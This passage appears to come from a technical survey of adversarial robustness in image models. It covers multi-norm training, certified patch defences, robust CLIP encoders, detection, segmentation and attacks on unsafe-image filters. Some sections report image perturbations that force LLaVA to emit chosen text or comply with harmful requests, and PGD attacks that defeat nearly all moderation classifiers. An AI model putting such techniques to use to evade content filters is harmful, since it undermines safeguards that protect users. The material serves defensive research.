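With the same 10,000 weak features as before, an ℓ∞ attacker with a bound of 0.06 can reverse them all, so a robust classifier has to use the reliable one. An ℓ1 attacker with a bound of 2 can reverse the reliable feature by moving it from 1 to −1. Reversing the weak ones would take a total change of 10,000 × 0.06 = 600, so a classifier robust to this attacker has to use the weak features. The theorem shows that no classifier can average less than 50% error over the two attacks, which is no better than always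 giving the same answer.

Shifts and rotations cause a similar conflict. If the features form a grid and the attacker can shift it by up to three positions in each direction, the reliable feature can land in any of 49 places. A classifier can avoid being misled by ignoring all 49 places, but then it depends on the weak features and fails under ℓ∞ attack. The conflict seems to be milder in photographs, which are more complicated than this task. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, training against several kinds of change usually added 5 to 10 percentage points of error compared with training against each one alone.

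There are three common ways to do it:

- Worst-case training attacks each image in every permitted way and trains on the version with the highest loss.
- Average training uses all the attacked versions.
- Random training picks one kind of attack each time, so it costs about as much as ordinary adversarial training.

The usual measure is union accuracy, the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every attack. It can't exceed the lowest of the separate accuracies, as *S2O* (2026) notes, and it can be much lower. If two attacks each fool a model on half the images, but on different halves, union accuracy is zero. According to Jiang and Singh, worst-case training gives the best union accuracy of the three but lowers clean accuracy more. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) refined worst-case training by combining the norms within a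 single attack that takes the most damaging kind of step each time.

Jiang and Singh identified ℓ∞ and ℓ1 as the pair of norms in greatest conflict at the usual CIFAR-10 bounds. An ℓ∞-trained network lost much of its ℓ∞ robustness after they trained it on ℓ1 examples for a single epoch. Their method, RAMP, adds a term to the worst-case loss that keeps the network's outputs on the two kinds of example similar, but only for images that the network still classifies correctly under ℓ∞ attack. This discourages changes that would reduce the network's existing robustness.

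RAMP reached 53.3% union accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet when it started from robust networks. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch reached 44.6%, with 81.2% clean accuracy. In Wang, Ye and colleagues' experiments, plain ℓ∞ training gave the same type of network only about 2 points more, both on clean images and under ℓ∞ attack alone, so covering two more norms may now reduce accuracy only slightly. *S2O* has since raised union accuracy further by adding a penalty on weight statistics to the same framework. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) found the same conflict between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ in certified training.

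An attacker can still combine changes against a model with high union accuracy. Tramèr and Boneh tested attacks that divide the allowed change between different kinds. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes helped the attacker little on CIFAR-10, but combining a small rotation with weak ℓ∞ noise lowered accuracy more than either did at full strength.

### Adversarial patches

A patch attack changes the pixels in a small region by any amount and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. An attacker can print the patch and stick it on an object, or paste it into an image file. Such a change can exceed any ℓ∞ bound smaller than the full brightness range, but defenders can cover the region because it is small.

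Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, turned this into a certified defence that works with any classifier. The defender doesn't need to know where the patch is, only the largest size it could have. For a patch of 32 × 32 pixels, about 2% of a 224 × 224 picture, the defence uses 36 square masks in a 6 × 6 grid. Each mask is 64 pixels wide and starts 33 pixels from the next, so the masks overlap enough for at least one to cover the whole patch wherever it is. The defence then works as follows:

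1. Classify 36 copies of the picture, each with a different mask.
2. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
3. If not, take each copy whose answer differs from the majority and add every mask in turn as a second mask.
4. If all 36 answers for one of these copies agree, return that answer.
5. If none of these copies passes, return the majority answer from the first round.

The certificate requires the classifier to label the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks. If it does, no patch of the permitted size can cause an error. One first-round mask hides the patch and gives the right answer, so the 36 copies can't all agree on a wrong one. A wrong minority answer fails the second round because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the right answer. If the majority answer is wrong, the copy with the hidden patch is in the minority and passes the second round with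 the right answer.

With a vision transformer on ImageNet, PatchCleanser had 83.9% clean accuracy, only slightly below the undefended transformer's 84.8%, and certified 62.1% of images against a patch covering 2% of the image. The best earlier defence had 54.6% clean accuracy and certified 26.0%. PatchCleanser's certified share falls as the patch grows, to 46.1% for a patch of 64 × 64 pixels and 20.5% for one covering a quarter of the image.

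Certified accuracy also falls when the attacker can choose the patch's shape or use more than one patch. In a test on 500 pictures, it was 68.2% against a square covering 1% of the picture, but 49.8% against any rectangle of that area. Two separate 1% squares reduced it to 45.8%, while a single 2% square left it at 63.2%. If the real patch is larger than the defender assumed, the guarantee no longer applies. Overestimating the size is safer, since it hardly affects clean accuracy and lowers certified accuracy only gradually.

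Unlike a smoothing radius, the certificate cannot be computed for a new upload, because the check needs the clean picture and its correct label. The 62.1% certified accuracy estimates how well the defence would work on pictures like those in the test set. Classifying one picture took 672 milliseconds. Using fewer, larger masks cut this to 79 milliseconds but lowered certified accuracy to 44.3%.

Later work has mostly extended the same idea. *PatchCURE* (2023) reduces the computation by letting the masks cover features inside the network instead of pixels. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) adapts PatchCleanser to classifiers that give an image several labels, and still describes it as the best certified patch defence for single-label classifiers.

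### Pictures on which robust classifiers disagree

Robustness near ordinary photographs does not show how a classifier treats pictures far from them. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) compared people with four robust ImageNet classifiers on such pictures, using two convolutional networks and two transformers. All four classifiers were trained with an ℓ∞ bound of 4/255, and their accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%.

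The researchers used a program that adjusted the inputs to BigGAN, an image generator, to search for images that one classifier confidently labelled as one class, such as "lion", and another as a different class, such as "race car". They made 1,008 images this way, covering every pair of classifiers and every pairing of eight classes. Sixty participants then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each image.

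Each of the four classifiers was tested on pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier. On these pictures, the classifiers predicted individual participants' choices with 48.6% to 51.3% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The majority judgement of the other participants predicted the same choices with 85.0% to 86.8% accuracy, so most of the pictures were not simply ambiguous. Even when all ten participants agreed, the classifiers' average scores were between 45.3% and 54.5%.

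The researchers' choice of pictures explains much of this. The two classifiers always give opposite answers, so whichever label a participant picks, one classifier is right and the other is wrong. The four scores must therefore average about 50%, however good the classifiers are. One classifier could still have scored much higher than the others. In a simulation, a classifier whose probabilities matched people's choices scored 85.5% to 87.9% on pictures made to target it. None of the four came close, so none was a much better guide to human judgement than the others. But the search is also designed to find each classifier's mistakes, so these scores do not show how often it would disagree with people about ordinary photographs.

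Scores were higher on pictures made without targeting the classifier being tested. Each of the four classifiers agreed with participants 64.6% to 72.0% of the time on pictures made with the other three. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust classifiers from RobustBench that were not used to make the pictures. These agreed with participants 60.7% to 73.2% of the time, with an average of 67.3%, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. This 14-point gap is better evidence of a general difference between robust classifiers and people, though it still comes from pictures chosen because robust classifiers disagreed about them.

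Among the 17 robust classifiers, those with higher accuracy under PGD did not agree more closely with people. The study compared only robust classifiers, so it does not show whether adversarial training had brought them closer to human judgement than ordinary training would have. Earlier experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which Reznik and colleagues cite, suggest that it can, because people tended to side with the robust classifier when it disagreed with an ordinary one about a generated picture.

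## Extending the defences to other image models

Many image models do more than classify pictures. They may draw boxes around objects, label every pixel, judge whether two pictures look alike or answer questions about a picture. When researchers say that a defence transfers to such a model, they can mean three different things:

- Method transfer: the defence works when developers apply it afresh to the new task.
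- Weight transfer: a network trained to be robust on one task stays robust when developers reuse its weights in another model.
- Proof transfer: a certificate covers the new kind of output, such as the position of a box.

A defence can extend in one of these ways without extending in the others. Adversarial training, for example, works on several of these tasks but does not prove that a model is robust on any of them.

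### CLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has an image encoder φ and a text encoder ψ. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million pictures with captions, so that a picture and its own caption get similar embeddings. To classify pictures with CLIP, a user writes a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a dog", and takes the class whose sentence best matches the picture:

predicted class = argmax over k of cos( φ(x), ψ(t_k) )

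Here t_k is the sentence for class k. The cosine similarity, cos, is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Researchers call this method zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no labelled examples of the classes.

Many other systems reuse CLIP's image encoder and inherit its weaknesses. The vision-language models LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, for example, pass its embeddings to a language model. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) found in *Robust CLIP* that CLIP's zero-shot accuracy, averaged over 13 datasets, fell from 73.1% on clean images to 0.0% under an ℓ∞ attack at 2/255.

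### TeCoA and FARE

TeCoA, by Mao and colleagues, was the first method for making CLIP's image encoder robust. It is ordinary adversarial training with the cosine similarities as class scores. The text encoder stays fixed, and the trainer adjusts the image encoder to lower

max over δ of −log( exp(s_y(x + δ)) / Σ_k exp(s_k(x + δ)) ),  where s_k(x) = cos( φ(x), ψ(t_k) )

One of TeCoA's two problems is that its labels and sentences come from ImageNet. Training protects an image's similarities to those thousand sentences but can distort its similarities to any other sentence.

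The other problem is that cosine similarity ignores the length of an embedding. The embeddings (3, 4) and (6, 8) point in the same direction, so they have the same similarity to every sentence, and TeCoA's loss is the same for both. But a language model that receives the raw numbers gets a different input for each.

Schlarmann and colleagues avoided both problems with FARE, which uses neither labels nor text. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, φ_orig, and trains the new one to lower

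max over δ of ‖ φ(x + δ) − φ_orig(x) ‖₂²

The new encoder's embedding of an attacked picture should therefore be close to the original encoder's embedding of the clean picture. The permitted changes include leaving the picture as it is, so a low loss also keeps the two encoders' embeddings of clean pictures close. This lets the new encoder replace the original in a finished system without retraining the rest.

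The researchers also proved that the similarity between an image and any sentence changes by at most 2/‖φ_orig(x)‖ times the distance between the original and new embeddings of the image. If the original embedding has length 10 and the new one is 0.5 away, no similarity can change by more than 0.1. FARE is still not a certified defence, because PGD does not give a proven limit on how far an attack could move the embedding.

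Schlarmann and colleagues ran FARE for two passes over ImageNet with ten PGD steps, which took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP from scratch.

### Robust encoders in vision-language models

The table gives average zero-shot accuracy on the 13 datasets and LLaVA's accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs. The attacks on LLaVA used gradients computed through the whole system. Nobody retrained LLaVA's language model for the new encoders.

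| Image encoder | Zero-shot, clean | Zero-shot, ℓ∞ 4/255 | LLaVA, clean | LLaVA, ℓ∞ 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 60.0% | 27.0% | 66.9% | 21.8% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.0% | 20.5% | 71.7% | 23.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 54.2% | 31.9% | 63.2% | 31.7% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1% | 32.4% | 68.3% | 30.5% |

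An encoder trained only on ImageNet photographs made a question-answering system much more robust, which is clear evidence of weight transfer. FARE's main advantage over TeCoA is its higher clean accuracy. At a training bound of 4/255, the two are about equally robust, and FARE's half-point lead in zero-shot accuracy comes from a single two-class dataset of tissue slides, on which neither encoder does better than guessing.

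The protection also transfers unevenly across datasets. Under attack at 4/255, the FARE encoder correctly classified 74.4% of images on STL-10, which has ten everyday classes, but only 12.7% on a dataset of car models and 2.6% on one of aircraft types. Telling similar aircraft apart depends on small details, which a small change to the picture can probably alter.

Clean accuracy fell more on some tasks than on VQAv2. With the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, LLaVA's accuracy on questions about text in pictures fell from 37.1% to 27.6%. Its F1 score on a test of recognising which objects were in a picture fell from 84.5 to 76.3.

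An attacker may want a particular answer, not just a wrong one. Schlarmann and colleagues chose six sentences, such as advice to sell one's stocks, and tried to make LLaVA output each of them for 25 pictures. With the original encoder, all 150 attempts succeeded, even at 2/255. With either encoder trained at 4/255, no attempt succeeded at 4/255. These attacks ran for 10,000 steps, and attacks of 500 steps were much less effective. Forcing an exact sentence is much harder than causing any error, though. Under untargeted attack, LLaVA with the FARE encoder still wrongly answered more than half of the questions it normally got right.

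Robust encoders also helped against images designed to make LLaVA comply with harmful requests. Under attacks with an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255, LLaVA complied with 24 of 40 requests when it used the original encoder and 15 when it used the FARE encoder. Without an attack, it complied with 13 when it used the FARE encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary because stronger attacks of this type may appear.

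Both methods leave the text encoder unprotected. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) applies a similar loss to CLIP's text encoder. TeCoA and FARE remain the usual baselines for image encoders. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (October 2026) reports higher clean accuracy than either in most of its tests.

### Judging which images look alike

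Search engines and copyright filters need to measure how similar two pictures look. Comparing pixels works badly, because shifting a picture slightly changes many pixel values. Perceptual metrics compare embeddings instead, often using the cosine similarity between the two pictures' CLIP embeddings. A service can use the same comparison to match uploads with known unsafe images.

NIGHTS is a dataset for testing these metrics. Each example has a reference picture and two variations, and a metric is correct if it picks the variation that people judged more like the reference. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) used NIGHTS to test CLIP encoders before and after robust training on ImageNet. The attacker could change only the reference picture. The results below are for an encoder based on ConvNeXt-B.

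| Encoder | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ 4/255 | ℓ2 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 90.6% | 74.3% | 66.1% |
| TeCoA | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.5% |
| Original CLIP, fine-tuned on NIGHTS | 95.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FARE, fine-tuned on NIGHTS | 95.3% | 85.6% | 81.6% |

Robust training improved clean accuracy on this task, although it lowered the same encoders' clean accuracy in image classification. Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial training suppresses features that mean little to people, which would help on a task that measures agreement with human judgement. The gain in clean accuracy disappeared after fine-tuning on NIGHTS, so robust training may mainly substitute for learning directly from human judgements.

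The fine-tuning raised the FARE encoder's robust accuracy by 11 points, which is surprising because it used only unattacked pictures and could easily have undone the robustness. The researchers speculate that NIGHTS is easy enough for the encoder to rely on a few features, and that robust training had already made those features hard to attack.

Weight transfer was much weaker on BAPPS, an older dataset where the task is to pick which of two distorted patches is closer to the original. The FARE encoder raised clean accuracy from 68.2% to 74.0%, but its accuracy under attack was only 19.0% at ℓ∞ 4/255 and 6.0% at ℓ2 3. Guessing would score about 50%, so an attacker could reverse most of the encoder's answers.

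The usual checks showed no sign of gradient masking. Running the attacks for longer made little difference, and Square Attack did no better than the gradient-based attacks.

### A certified measure of similarity

Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) built *LipSim*, a perceptual metric with certified robustness. They trained a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 to imitate DreamSim, a leading metric that combines three encoders, then fine-tuned the network on NIGHTS. The network's embeddings have length 1, and because its Lipschitz constant is 1, a change δ to a picture moves the embedding by at most ‖δ‖₂.

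For a reference picture x and variations x₀ and x₁, the metric's lead is the difference between their two distances from x. With embeddings of length 1, this lead depends on f(x) only through its product with f(x₀) − f(x₁). An attacker who changes x by δ can therefore reduce the lead by at most ‖δ‖₂ · ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖₂, which gives the certificate

radius = lead / ‖ f(x₀) − f(x₁) ‖₂

If the distances are 0.30 and 0.40 and the embeddings of the variations are 0.5 apart, the order cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The proof transfers from classifiers with the same Lipschitz limit, but the certificate now covers a comparison between pictures instead of a class.

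The most robust version that imitates DreamSim agreed with people on 82.89% of the NIGHTS examples. That agreement was certified on 66.39% of the examples at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 and on 23.46% at 108/255. The smaller radius allows a change of one brightness step in only about 1,300 colour values.

LipSim can also resist larger changes, but without proof. In Croce and colleagues' tests, its most robust version kept 53.1% accuracy against changes of up to 3 in ℓ2 norm and 32.8% against changes of up to 4/255 in ℓ∞ norm. The FARE encoder, which was not trained on NIGHTS, did much better, with 66.1% and 74.3%. FARE is therefore the better choice against known attacks, while LipSim is useful where a guarantee against very small changes is worth some loss of accuracy.

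### Object detection

An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. An attacker can therefore make it miss objects, detect objects that aren't there, or give objects the wrong class or box position. The detector's training loss has one part for the classes and another for the box positions, and PGD can increase either or both.

The definition of robust accuracy has to change too, because a predicted box rarely matches the true box exactly. The usual measure of the match is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A predicted box normally counts as correct if it has the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5. For example, a 10 × 10 box that is 3 pixels too far to the right passes with an IoU of 70/130, or 0.54, but at 4 pixels the IoU drops to 60/140, or 0.43, and the box fails. Average precision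 at this threshold (AP50) combines the share of objects found with the share of reported boxes that are correct.

Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, found that earlier defences had been tested against weak attacks. The developers of one defence, AARD, reported 41.5% AP50 under an attack on the detector's classifications with an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255. When Li and colleagues kept that bound but reduced PGD's step size from 8/255 to 2/255, AP50 fell to 0.7%, which is lower than for an undefended object detector.

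Most object detectors start from a backbone, a network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and add parts that predict boxes around objects. Earlier defences started from an ordinary backbone and used adversarial training only on the detection data. Li and colleagues started from an adversarially trained backbone instead. The table shows their results for Faster R-CNN, an object detector, on the Pascal VOC dataset. The attack targets the predicted classes and can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its full range.

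| Backbone and training | Clean AP50 | AP50 under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backbone, no defence | 80.4% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary backbone, adversarial training | 58.5% | 19.0% |
| Robust backbone, same adversarial training | 64.7% | 29.0% |
| Robust backbone, kept frozen | 64.5% | 30.0% |
| Robust backbone, small updates | 69.7% | 32.2% |

Replacing the backbone added 10 points under attack with no other change to the training. The frozen backbone is the clearest evidence that the weights transfer, because its weights came entirely from image classification. But the box-finding parts still needed adversarial training, so a robust backbone alone may not be enough.

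The backbone also mattered more than the type of object detector. On COCO, a larger dataset, three very different designs with the same robust backbone scored between 25.2% and 27.7% under attack at 4/255. Switching to a backbone with higher robust accuracy on ImageNet raised the scores to between 31.7% and 32.4%. However, adversarial examples made for one detector worked better on others with the same backbone, so an attacker could use a public robust backbone to prepare attacks on a private system built on it.

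These scores come from 20 PGD steps, because AutoAttack was too slow and partly specific to classification. They are probably looser upper bounds on robustness than the usual scores for classifiers.

The protection from adversarially training an object detector can also be quite specific to the attack used in training. *AdROD* (2026) tested detectors with attacks on stop signs and found that training against a different style of stop-sign patch gave some protection, while training against patches on people gave noticeably less.

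Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, tried a defence that does not depend on a particular attack. They limited the Lipschitz constant of SSD, an older object detector, and combined this with adversarial training. On attacks not used in training, AP50 was up to 15 points higher than for an ordinary SSD with the same adversarial training. The method transferred to object detection without its proof of robustness, because Lébé and colleagues did not limit the part that predicts box positions, and because the detector then discards overlapping boxes, a step that is hard to certify.

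### Segmentation

A segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel, such as road, sky or person. An attacker who wants to ruin the whole output may have to change the classes of more than 100,000 pixels with one small alteration to the image.

Ordinary PGD is a weak attack on segmentation models. It adds up the cross-entropy loss over all pixels, and the pixels that are already most wrong have the largest gradients, so much of the attack is spent on pixels the model already misclassifies. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, used losses that ignore such pixels or give them less weight. They also started each attack at twice the permitted perturbation bound and then reduced it, which kept the search from getting stuck. Their test, SEA, runs three of these attacks and keeps the result that is worst for the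 model.

The choice of score also matters. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels given the right class, so a large background can dominate it. If background covers 90% of a picture and a model labels everything as background, its pixel accuracy is 90% even though it has missed every object. Mean IoU is the average of the overlap for each class, so a missed class counts as zero however small it is. In this example, with one class of object, mean IoU is 45%.

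The SEA attack reduced the pixel accuracy of an earlier defence, DDC-AT, from 92.8% to 0.2% on Pascal VOC at ℓ∞ 2/255. Croce and colleagues then trained their own models, starting from robust ImageNet backbones. In their best-known result, a model with a ConvNeXt-T backbone had 92.7% pixel accuracy on clean images and 71.7% at 8/255. Its mean IoU fell much further, from about 75% to 34.6%, so the model still missed many of the objects.

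The robust backbone mainly saved training time on Pascal VOC. With two PGD steps and 50 epochs, a model that started from an ordinary backbone had 2.6% pixel accuracy at 4/255, while one that started from a robust backbone had 86.7%. Starting from the ordinary backbone took 300 epochs to reach a similar accuracy, 86.5%. With five PGD steps, 300 epochs from an ordinary backbone again matched 50 from a robust one. On ADE20K, a harder dataset, starting from a robust backbone also gave higher accuracy after the same amount of training, 55.5% compared with 52.2% at 4/255.

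SEA has no black-box attack, so it could overestimate the robustness of a defence that masks gradients. This is less of a concern for these models, which use plain adversarial training.

### Certificates for boxes

Randomized smoothing chooses a class by a vote over noisy copies of an image, but the position of a bounding box's edge is a number. Averaging that position over the copies works badly because one extreme value can move the mean a long way. If a box's left edge is at 100 in four copies and at 600 in a fifth, the mean is 200 but the median is still 100.

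Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, therefore used the median. They proved that after any change with an ℓ2 length below ε, the new median lies between two percentiles of the values from the original noisy copies:

lower percentile = Φ(−ε/σ),  upper percentile = Φ(ε/σ)

With their settings, ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, these are the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. If those percentiles for a box's left edge are 98 and 105, no permitted change can move the median edge outside that range. The method bounds the other three edges in the same way and tries all 16 combinations of extreme positions. It certifies the box if the worst combination has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box and the class is the same at both percentiles.

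The object detector may list the same boxes in a different order for each noisy copy, so the method first matches them up. It groups boxes by class and region of the picture, then sorts each group by position. Mistakes in matching make the ranges wider and the certificates weaker.

The defence was far from practical. On COCO, the object detector YOLOv3 had 48.66% AP50 without smoothing and 32.04% with it. Certified AP50 was only 4.18%, and the defence needed 2,000 noisy copies of every picture. An attack on the smoothed system reduced the share of objects found by only 1.1%. Chiang and colleagues took this as a sign that the certificate greatly understated the system's robustness. But the attack used only 20 steps and estimated its gradients from five noisy copies, so a stronger one might have done more damage.

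### Certificates for pixels

Smoothing needs less adaptation for segmentation, because each pixel still gets a class. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes a 2021 method by Fischer and colleagues that takes a vote at every pixel, certifies the pixels where the top class wins by enough and abstains on the rest. With a 0.1% chance of error at each of a million pixels, about a thousand certificates could be wrong, so the method has to control the chance of even one error in the whole picture. A later version gave stronger certificates but took 1,204 seconds per picture.

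Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, used Lipschitz networks instead. Each correctly labelled pixel gets its own radius R from its lead, as in classification. An attacker who wants to change several pixels at once has to divide a limited total change in the output between them. An attack of ℓ2 length ε can therefore change a set of pixels only if

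sum of R² over those pixels ≤ ε²

To find the worst case, the program sorts the pixels from least to most robust and adds up their squared radii until the sum reaches ε². If every pixel had a radius of 0.1, an attack of length 1 could change at most 100 of them, or about 0.01% of a 1024 × 1024 picture. Certifying the pixels one at a time would give no guarantee against this attack, because its length exceeds every pixel's radius.

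The calculation takes less than 0.1 seconds for a picture of that size and is about 600 times faster than smoothing that gives comparable certificates. It can understate the model's robustness, because it allows for any change in the output within the Lipschitz limit, including changes that no altered picture would cause.

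## Unsafe-image detectors under attack

Most unsafe-image detectors are binary safe/unsafe classifiers, so PGD works against them with little adaptation. Many also depend on the ordinary CLIP encoder, whose zero-shot accuracy falls to zero under small adversarial perturbations. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured the accuracy of eight detectors and attacked the seven whose internals are public.

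### How the detectors work

Four of the eight put a small classifier on top of CLIP's image encoder, φ. One of them, Q16, compares the picture's embedding with two fixed ones, t_neg for morally negative pictures and t_pos for morally positive ones:

unsafe if cos( φ(x), t_neg ) > cos( φ(x), t_pos )

Qu and colleagues explain that Q16's developer started with the embeddings of two plain sentences, then adjusted them on 2,941 labelled pictures until they separated the two classes well. Comparing a picture's embedding with these two amounts to checking which side of a flat boundary it lies on, so Q16 is a linear classifier on CLIP's embeddings. An attack succeeds if it pushes the picture's embedding across that boundary.

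The filter built into the image generator Stable Diffusion works in a similar way. It blocks a generated picture if the picture's embedding is too close to that of any of 20 concepts, such as "nude" and "sex". LAION, which publishes large image datasets, has an NSFW ("not safe for work") detector that passes the embedding through a small neural network. The fourth, MultiHeaded, has five linear classifiers, one each for sexual, violent, shocking, hateful and political pictures. Its developers trained it on only 800 AI-generated images.

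NudeNet detects only sexual content. Its developers trained a whole Xception network on about 160,000 automatically labelled pictures instead of using CLIP.

The other three detectors are general vision-language models: LLaVA, InstructBLIP and OpenAI's GPT-4V. Qu and colleagues gave each model three prompts about every picture and took the majority verdict. The models often answer in whole sentences, so a small language model sorted the answers into safe, unsafe and uncertain. Refusals counted as unsafe.

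A vision-language model can cover any category that a prompt describes, but it is slow and expensive. GPT-4V took about three seconds and cost two cents per picture. Newer models built for moderation are faster. *SafeVision* (2025) introduced one that follows a policy written by the user and answers in under a tenth of a second.

### Accuracy by category

To build a test set, Qu and colleagues searched two public collections, LAION-5B for web pictures and Lexica for AI-generated ones. Their 158 search phrases covered 11 categories of unsafe content from an OpenAI policy. Three of the researchers labelled the results, sometimes disagreeing, and removed pictures they could not judge. This left 10,146 pictures, of which 4,048 were unsafe. The safe pictures came from the same searches, so they are harder to tell from the unsafe ones than photographs of cats and dogs would be.

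The study scores each detector by F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged pictures that are unsafe, with recall, the share of unsafe pictures that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives F1 scores for the five detectors that cover the most categories. A dash means the detector does not cover that category.

| Category | Q16 | MultiHeaded | LLaVA | InstructBLIP | GPT-4V |
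|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.533 | 0.292 | 0.210 | 0.270 | 0.423 |
| Harassment | 0.475 | – | 0.189 | 0.368 | 0.681 |
| Violence | 0.648 | 0.426 | 0.550 | 0.615 | 0.738 |
| Self-harm | 0.483 | – | 0.590 | 0.333 | 0.590 |
| Sexual | – | 0.757 | 0.780 | 0.777 | 0.847 |
| Shocking | 0.784 | 0.749 | 0.800 | 0.697 | 0.839 |
| Illegal activity | 0.571 | – | 0.519 | 0.687 | 0.780 |
| Deception | 0.652 | – | 0.332 | 0.506 | 0.673 |
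| Political | 0.482 | 0.600 | 0.266 | 0.660 | 0.780 |
| Health | 0.498 | – | 0.575 | 0.545 | 0.492 |
| Spam | – | – | 0.054 | 0.490 | 0.537 |

On sexual pictures, Stable Diffusion's filter scored 0.785, LAION's detector 0.738 and NudeNet 0.624. LAION's detector also covers harassment, where it scored 0.449.

GPT-4V had or tied for the highest score in every category except hate and health. Its F1 over all the pictures was 0.709, compared with 0.559 for InstructBLIP and 0.549 for LLaVA. Flagging every picture as unsafe would score 0.57 on this dataset, slightly better than the other two vision-language models did. GPT-4V scored only 0.61 with the simplest prompt, which did not define "unsafe".

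F1 counts missed pictures and false alarms equally, which can hide a difference that matters to a moderation service. On hateful pictures, Q16 had a higher F1 than GPT-4V, but it missed 30.6% of the unsafe ones, while GPT-4V missed 14.4%. GPT-4V's F1 was lower because it wrongly flagged 42.5% of the safe pictures, compared with 16.6% for Q16.

### AI-generated pictures

Several detectors did worse on AI-generated pictures than on pictures from the web. For sexual content, F1 fell from 0.833 to 0.727 for Stable Diffusion's filter, from 0.783 to 0.678 for LAION's detector and from 0.650 to 0.596 for NudeNet. MultiHeaded, which was trained only on AI-generated pictures, improved from 0.692 to 0.815.

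Qu and colleagues traced part of the drop to differences in style and layout between generated pictures and the photographs that some detectors learned from. They added these features to real unsafe photographs at varying strengths, and kept 153 versions, made from 17 photographs, that still showed the original content. Q16, NudeNet and LAION's detector generally made more mistakes as the features became stronger. The sample is small, but comparing versions of the same photograph isolates the cause better than comparing two collections of different pictures.

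The result for Stable Diffusion's filter is surprising, because it is meant to check generated pictures. Selection bias may explain some of the result. Most of the Lexica pictures came from Stable Diffusion, and if some users had the filter on, the pictures it blocked would never have reached the gallery.

LLaVA's F1 over all categories was 0.426 on web images and 0.634 on generated ones. Part of this difference arises because 44% of the generated images were unsafe, compared with 36% of the web images. A larger share of unsafe images raises F1 even if a detector is no better at recognising them.

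### What the robustness averages include

For the robustness test, Qu and colleagues drew 500 pictures that a detector had classified correctly, and repeated the draw three times. They altered each picture in four ways within an ℓ∞ bound of 0.01, or about 2.55/255:

- random Gaussian noise
- FGSM, with its single gradient step
- PGD, with up to 100 steps
- DeepFool, which looks for the shortest path to the decision boundary, also with up to 100 steps

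The table gives the percentage of images from the web that each detector still classified correctly under attack, except for the last column, which gives the PGD result for generated images. GPT-4V is missing because these attacks need gradients, which OpenAI does not provide.

| Detector | Noise | FGSM | DeepFool | PGD | Average of the four | PGD, generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
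| Q16 | 100.0 | 49.7 | 17.0 | 0.2 | 41.7 | 0.1 |
| MultiHeaded | 100.0 | 70.7 | 32.1 | 0.1 | 50.7 | 0.1 |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | 100.0 | 60.3 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 41.3 | 0.0 |
| LAION's NSFW detector | 99.9 | 60.3 | 42.3 | 0.1 | 50.7 | 0.0 |
| NudeNet | 100.0 | 10.5 | 9.2 | 0.0 | 29.9 | 0.3 |
| LLaVA | 94.5 | 78.4 | 45.8 | 71.2 | 72.5 | 58.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 99.5 | 62.1 | 16.3 | 47.2 | 56.3 | 56.5 |

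Qu and colleagues summarise robustness as the average of the four results, which is between 29% and 51% for the five conventional detectors across the two sets of pictures. One of the four results is for random noise, which is not an attack and adds about 25 points to every average. Without it, the averages would range from about 5% to 34%.

Even an average over the three real attacks overstates robustness, because an attacker can use the one that works best. Under PGD, the conventional detectors kept between 0.0% and 0.3% of their correct answers. They have essentially no robustness, even at a perturbation bound well below the 4/255 usually used for ImageNet.

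This also weakens two of the study's conclusions. Qu and colleagues found that detectors built on CLIP resist attacks better than NudeNet, and that most detectors are easier to attack on generated pictures than on web pictures. For the conventional detectors, both differences come from FGSM and DeepFool and disappear under PGD. The differences may reflect how much effort an attack takes, but none of these detectors withstands a strong attack.

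The scores also leave out pictures that a detector got wrong before any attack, though robust accuracy usually counts these as failures. If a detector is right on 80% of pictures and is still right on half of those under attack, its score here is 50%, but its robust accuracy is 40%.

### Why the vision-language scores are probably too high

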